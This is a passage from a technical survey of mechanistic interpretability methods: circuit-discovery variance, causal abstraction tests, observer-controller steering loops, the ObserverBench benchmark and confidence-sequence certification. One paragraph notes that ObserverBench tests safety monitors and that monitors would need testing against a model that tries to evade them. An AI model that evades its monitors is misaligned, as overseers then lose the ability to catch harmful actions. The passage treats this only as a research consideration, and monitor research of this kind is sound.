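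Some of this instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP. Both methods move the input in steps from one prompt to the other. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, while CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds up the results. Suppose that over five steps, the activation and gradient are constant until the last step, when the activation rises by 1 and the gradient goes from 0 to 5. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 and CEAP gives 5, which is the activation's actual contribution. When Wu and colleagues resampled the prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more across four models and three tasks.

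A better estimator doesn't help when the network handles different wordings differently. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2-small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them, so a map averaged over both would describe neither. In one case, patching a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt into another prompt made the model favour singular verbs.

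These findings seem to conflict with the average overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing prompts, but both results can be correct. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Their own example is more encouraging, since many templates shared a circuit and two maps might have covered them all. The difficulty is knowing which templates belong together. An analyst can map each template separately and average only the maps that agree, but a new template may still need another map.

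### Is any map "the" mechanism?

Erramilli treats the basis and the prompt distribution as inputs to the method, because the network's responses can't determine them. On this view, a map depends on those choices but isn't arbitrary, since anyone who repeats the same interventions on the same prompts should get the same numbers.

A map can be correct in this sense and still not explain what a component does. A large effect shows that changing the component changes the output, but not what information the component holds. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) call the algorithm a faithful simplification if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

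The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have for a different input. Suppose a network answers "yes" when A comes before B, and an analyst thinks a certain coordinate holds the finished detector for this pattern, though it might hold only "the previous letter is A". The analyst runs the network on "C, B", where the answer is "no", and replaces the coordinate's value with its value from another run.

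| Letters in the other run | Answer if the coordinate holds the detector | Answer if it holds "previous letter is A" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Yes | Yes |
| A, C | No | Yes |

Copying from "A, B" changes the answer under both hypotheses, so an effect map based on that pair would show the same large effect for the coordinate in either case. Copying from "A, C" distinguishes the two hypotheses. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

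Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this accuracy compares only outputs, so it doesn't directly check whether the network's intermediate steps match the algorithm's. They require translations between activations and the algorithm's variables in both directions, and four kinds of agreement on most inputs:

- Each step of the algorithm, given the network's own intermediate state, produces the network's next state.
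- The algorithm, run from the start, agrees with the network after every step.
- Replacing any one step of the network with the algorithm's version leaves the output unchanged.
- Replacing all the steps up to any point also leaves it unchanged.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking single steps isn't enough. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Erramilli's write-back test resembles replacing a single step, since it substituted a reconstruction for the detector and checked the output.

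The analyst still has to make choices in these stricter tests. Palumbo and colleagues' definition of a valid interpretation depends on how the network is divided into steps and on the distribution of inputs, and causal abstraction requires a proposed match between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. But a tested algorithm can also explain why maps differ. The program "A followed by B" predicts an additive map in the native basis, a pair term in the restricted one, and the share of variance that an additive fit will miss for any mix of letters. An account that predicts such changes in advance is a better-supported description of the mechanism than any single map. For most behaviours of large language models, we don't yet have an algorithm precise enough to test this way.

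## Does an accurate map predict and guide new interventions?

A good effect map can match the results of patching every component, predict the results of new interventions, and help an analyst choose an intervention that does what they want. These are separate standards, and a map that predicts well can still lead to bad choices. Suppose an analyst wants to lower the Bob–Alice margin by 1 on every prompt and has two masks to choose from.

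| | Drop on prompt 1 | Drop on prompt 2 | Average drop | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mask B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An analyst who knows only the average drops will choose mask A, because its average is exactly 1. But mask A misses the target by 1 on both prompts, while mask B misses by 0.2. The map of averages is correct, but it leaves out how much the effects vary, which matters for this choice.

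### Acting on an estimate

In engineering, "control" means holding a quantity at a chosen value by repeatedly measuring and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Erramilli divides control of a neural network into four parts: the internal state the analyst wants to change, an observer, a controller and an edit. The observer is a formula that estimates the state from activations or other readings. The controller is a rule that sets the size of the edit from this estimate, and the edit moves the activations along a chosen direction. The network continues from the edited activations, and the cycle repeats.

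*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar division for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Its observer and controller are both linear, which makes them fast enough to use while the model is running.

A loop can appear to reach its target when the true state has not. Suppose the state is 0, the target is 1, and the observer's estimate is 0.2 too high. If each edit moves the state and the estimate equally and halves the measured error, that error falls from 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.2, and eventually almost to zero. The estimate is then about 1, but the state is only about 0.8. If each edit instead moves the state half as far as the estimate, the state ends near 0.4.

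In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli gives a formula for the error after N edits, which is exact when the state and the estimate are both linear in the activations:

final error = pᴺê − m − ρ(1 − pᴺ)ê.

Here ê is the error the observer measures at the start, and p is the share of that error left after each edit. The starting mismatch m is the true state minus the estimate. The response mismatch ρ is the relative difference between how far an edit moves the true state and how far it moves the estimate. In the last example, ê = 0.8, m = −0.2 and ρ = −0.5, so after many edits the error is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

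The formula also shows that the observer's estimate only has to be right at the start and along the directions in which the edits can move the activations. Errors in other directions don't affect the loop, so control can still work well when the estimate is poor overall.

Erramilli tested the formula on small transformers, whose responses are not exactly linear. Its predictions correlated at 0.952 with the actual final errors and had the correct sign in 96% of cases. After a simple rescaling fitted on other models, they were off by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.302 for predictions based on the starting mismatch alone.

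### Does a better observer give better control?

The original preprint had already tested the loop on the small transformer trained on two hidden Markov models. Anyone who knows the two models can calculate the exact probabilities of their hidden states from the symbols so far. Erramilli expressed each pair of probabilities as log-odds, the logarithm of their ratio. The log-odds for one model were the state to control, and those for the other were an unrelated state that should not change.

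In the first test, Erramilli compared ten observers while keeping the network, controller, edit direction and target the same. The observers included the exact calculation, a linear probe (a linear formula fitted to the activations), noisy and coarse estimates, and one that used only the latest symbol. Observers with larger estimation errors generally produced larger control errors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 (1 means the two rankings agree completely).

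This is a useful check that observer quality affects control, but some of the observers were deliberately bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The two best observers were the exact log-odds and the linear probe, which predicted them with an R² of about 0.99, and the probe sometimes gave slightly better control.

Erramilli attributes this to the difference between what the symbols imply and what the network represents. Suppose the correct log-odds are 2.0, the network represents them as 1.8, and the target is 3.0. A controller that uses the correct value will add 1.0 and leave the network at 2.8, while one that uses a probe reading of 1.8 will add 1.2 and reach the target. The exact calculation estimates the hidden state better, but the edit acts on the network's representation of it. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it separately.

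In the second test, the observer estimated the target state plus half of the unrelated one, and the edit direction was mixed in the same proportion. Without control, the average squared distance from the target was 25.02. The mixed system reduced it to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 that the exact observer achieved with an unmixed edit. But movement of the unrelated state rose from 0.037 to 0.079, a side effect that an analyst who checked only the target would have missed.

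The test can't show whether the observer caused the side effect, because the edit direction changed too. An edit that points partly towards the unrelated state will move that state even if the observer is perfect. To separate the two causes, the analyst would also have to test the mixed observer with the clean direction and the clean observer with the mixed direction.

Such combinations don't always work. In the later experiment on small transformers, Erramilli compared observers with and without a term for the product of two features, each with its own edit direction. When the target depended on the product, the observer with the product term had 29% lower tracking error and did better in 11 of 12 models. Swapping the edit directions made the loop unstable in 10 of the 12 models, so this experiment couldn't isolate the observer's contribution either.

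### Better predictions, same choices

In network tomography, from which mechanistic tomography takes its equation, Roughan, Thorup and Zhang found in 2003 that the size of the error in estimated internet traffic was not by itself a good guide to how well routing based on the estimate would perform (cited in Erramilli). For example, suppose two flows share every link on their routes. If an estimate overstates one flow and understates the other by the same amount, it still gives the correct load on each link, even if both errors are large. A much smaller error in the estimated load on a nearly full link could lead to routing that causes congestion.

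The ObserverBench paper comes with a public benchmark of tasks for studying this gap in neural networks. Each task fixes the network, the information available to the observer, the allowed interventions, the rule for choosing among them, and the loss, which measures how badly the chosen intervention misses its goal. Researchers supply only the observer, either as code or as a table of predictions.

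One task uses the 13 name-mover heads in GPT-2-small. Erramilli fitted observers to 160 masks, then used the observers to choose from 320 new masks, in ten groups of 32. The goal was to lower the Bob–Alice margin by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. For each target, Erramilli picked the mask whose predicted average drop was closest to it and applied that mask to every test prompt.

With a separate effect for each head, the error in predicted average drops was 0.486. Adding interactions between the three groups of heads reduced it to 0.395, but the loss from the chosen masks hardly changed, falling from 1.016 to 1.015. The interaction terms helped find masks whose averages were closer to the goal, but the effects of those masks varied more across prompts, as with mask A. Even someone who knew the averages perfectly would have found the best mask in only 3 of 30 choices.

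Erramilli then fitted an observer to the loss itself, using the same masks and the same kinds of terms as an observer of average effects. This reduced the loss by 22.6%, from 1.076 to 0.833. Leaving the network alone would have given an even lower loss of 0.750, but the test did not include that option. The intact model had also failed the accuracy check for the task.

A follow-up on new prompts fixed both problems.

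| Intended drop | Loss compared with choosing by average effect | Loss compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4% lower | 46.2% higher |
| 1.0 | 18.5% lower | 10.9% lower |
| 1.5 | 10.7% lower | 28.6% lower |

Predicting the loss beat predicting the average effect for every goal, but for the smallest drop, not intervening was better than either. The main test was the middle row. Erramilli chose it because a pilot had given favourable results there, and he added the other two rows afterwards. On a copying task in Qwen2.5-7B, predicting the loss led to an 8.9% lower loss than predicting the average effect.

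ObserverBench also covers safety monitors, where the same problem can arise when some violations are more harmful than others. If a reviewer can stop only one of two policy violations, correctly labeling both does not show which is more harmful. In one task, a monitor perfectly separated violations from permitted actions but still used a limited number of interventions poorly because it did not account for their consequences. These tasks compare monitors under a fixed policy, and Erramilli notes that a good monitor would still need testing against a model that tries to evade it.

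### Learning from earlier interventions

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) studies whether a system can use past interventions on its own components to predict and choose new ones. In the main experiments, the network was fixed. A separate model, a series of decision trees, learned to predict how much removing a pair of components would change the network's output.

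The test networks had 24 components with planted roles. Some pairs were redundant, so the network lost a function only when both components were removed. Other pairs were complementary, so removing either component stopped the function. The learner always measured all 24 single removals, plus some of the 276 possible pair removals.

Across 30 networks, increasing the number of measured pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average error on unseen pairs from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.629 to 0.883. In another 30 networks, Tomaszewski shuffled the measured effects among the pairs before fitting, which raised the error from 0.014 to 0.074. The model had therefore learned which pairs produced which effects, not just the usual size of an effect.

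Adding the two single effects often worked better than using the learned model. In a separate experiment on 20 networks, addition had an average error of 0.0039 on unseen pairs, compared with 0.0268 for the learned model, because most pairs hardly interacted. On relationships chosen to include interactions, the learned model did better, with an error of 0.028 compared with 0.054 for addition. It also identified the direction of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs but only 18% of complementary pairs.

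Tomaszewski then used both methods to choose which of six pairs to remove, to try to change the output least. Each decision is scored by its regret, which is 0 for the best available choice and 1 for the worst.

| Type of decision | Adding single effects | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to redundancy | 0.329 | 0.012 |
| Sensitive to complementary pairs | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.211 |
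| Average | 0.286 | 0.261 |

Both methods did better than random choices, which had an average regret of 0.383. The difference between the two methods' averages was not statistically significant, and it depends on the experiment having equal numbers of each type of decision. If 80% of decisions were ordinary and the rest were split evenly, average regret would be about 0.09 for addition and 0.23 for the learned model. A natural improvement would be to keep the sum of the single effects and train the model to predict only how far the combined effect departs from that sum.

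In earlier experiments on image classifiers, too, predicting the effects of interventions did not always help in choosing them. A learned model predicted which units to duplicate as protection against later damage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, its choices gave 0.55 points higher accuracy after damage than choosing the best of several repairs tried directly, with the same number of trials. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the advantage was 0.03 points (95% interval −0.31 to 0.37), even though the model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the measured benefits.

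### When can the analyst stop testing?

Analysts often look at the results while they are still running interventions, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of tests in advance. If they check repeatedly and stop when the result looks good, they will draw a wrong conclusion more than 5% of the time.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true average. The simplest version applies to any score between 0 and 1. After n tests, the interval extends on either side of the measured average by

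√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²).

The allowed chance of error, δₙ, shrinks with each test so that the total over all tests is 5%. After 2,000 tests, the interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 if the number of tests is fixed in advance. Being free to stop at any time therefore more than doubles the width.

A version based on betting is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, a program starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against that value before each test. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The program can therefore reject a value once betting against it has turned the dollar into 20.

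Asiaee applied both versions to groups of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2-small. Each test copied the heads' activations from a normal IOI prompt into an altered one and measured what share of the original margin this restored. The group of 13 heads restored an average share of 0.972. Showing that this average was above 0.90 took 102 tests with betting and 1,875 with the simpler method. Asiaee separately tested a digit classifier, checking the interval after every ten tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true average in 96.6% of 500 runs.

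The guarantee also holds if the analyst uses earlier results to choose the next intervention, as long as the analysis corrects for how the interventions were chosen. Suppose 10% of the planned interventions are strong, half of the strong ones fail, and none of the others do, so the true failure rate is 5%. If the analyst draws 70% of tests from the original plan and uses only strong interventions for the other 30%, strong ones make up 37% of the tests and the raw failure rate is 18.5%. Multiplying each strong result by 0.10/0.37 and each other result by 0.90/0.63 gives the correct estimate of 5%.

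This makes adaptive testing valid but not necessarily faster. Asiaee used simplified versions of the digit classifier to compare random tests with adaptive tests, which focused on earlier failures. Showing that one version agreed with the original less than 70% of the time took a median of 88 random tests or 118 adaptive ones. Showing that another agreed at least 90% of the time took 1,217 random tests or 3,800 adaptive ones. Each median comes from only five runs, and adaptive testing was faster in three of the five comparisons for the first version.

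The guarantee covers the average of the chosen score, so its usefulness depends on whether that score is suitable. The GPT-2 score caps recovery at 100%. If a patch restored 50% of the margin on half of the prompts and 150% on the rest, the score would be 0.75, although the average recovery would be 100%. An analyst who tests many components and reports the best also needs wider intervals, because a component may look good by chance. For the 144 heads of GPT-2-small, the simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 144.

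The guarantee also applies only to the kind of intervention that the analyst sampled. One simplified digit classifier kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When Asiaee swapped each of those units' activations between images with a probability of 10%, the classifier agreed with the original in 99% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At a probability of 50%, agreement fell to 69%. A certificate based on mild interventions therefore doesn't cover a strong intervention that an analyst later uses the map to choose.
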